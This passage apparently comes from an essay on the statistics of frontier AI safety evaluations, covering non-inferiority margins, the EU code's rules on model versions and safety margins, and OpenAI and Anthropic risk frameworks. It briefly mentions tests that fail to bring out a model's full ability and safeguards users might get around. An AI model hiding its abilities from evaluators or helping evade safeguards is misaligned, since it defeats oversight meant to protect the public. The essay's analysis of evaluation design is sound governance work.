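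A stricter reading, like a non-inferiority trial, requires the upper confidence limit for the increase to be below a stated margin. With a margin of 5 points and 50 measurements of each model, an equally dangerous new model would pass only about 35% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take 198 measurements of each, so the developer would have a reason to run larger studies instead of smaller ones. If the developer used ten independent benchmarks, each with an 80% chance of passing, the new model would pass all ten only about 11% of the time.

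The code treats a model with different tools or safeguards as a different version, and its comparisons between models refer to single versions. Once a model is on the market, the developer must normally give external evaluators access to the most capable version or versions with regard to the risk, and to the corresponding versions with the fewest safeguards. Finding the most capable version is a selection problem of the kind Bechhofer studied, but the code does not specify a confidence level or a minimum difference. Because the code permits more than one version, a developer could instead submit every version that might be the most capable.

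The code requires another safety margin for deciding whether a model's risk is acceptable. This margin has to allow for later improvements in capability, tests that did not bring out the model's full ability, and safeguards that users might get around. δ does not account for these errors. The developer chooses the size of the margin and must explain it in a report to the EU's AI Office.

### Developers' own frameworks

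The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists safety frameworks from five developers, including version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025). Anthropic and OpenAI have since published newer documents.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires evaluations before deployment to check whether a model may have reached a higher risk tier. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because better tools and prompts may later reveal more. It applies "appropriate safety margins" when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but does not state their size. It gives the example of treating a model as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. This is similar to comparing an upper confidence bound with the threshold, but OpenAI relies on an overall judgement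 of the evidence and doesn't specify a confidence level.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closer to using one model to represent others. The company's regular risk reports cover all its publicly deployed models, and internal models that could pose certain risks significantly greater than those it has already reported. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together and says it will justify the grouping. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly.

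The policy does not define "significantly" as a number of points or a ratio. It does give numbers elsewhere, but for other purposes. For example, one of its thresholds for automated research is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, which describes a dangerous capability, not a difference between two models.

An earlier version of the policy did contain a numerical buffer, which Anthropic (2026) calls a "6x scaling buffer" on the policy's web page. This buffer was a multiple of the scale of training instead of a number of points, so the laboratory in the running example would have to know how scores rise with scale to use it. If each doubling of scale added 2 points, a sixfold increase would add about 5.2, slightly more than the 5-point margin. In its October 2024 review, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its techniques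 could not predict such buffers with confidence. It relied on observations and rough predictions instead, and changed the policy to reflect this.
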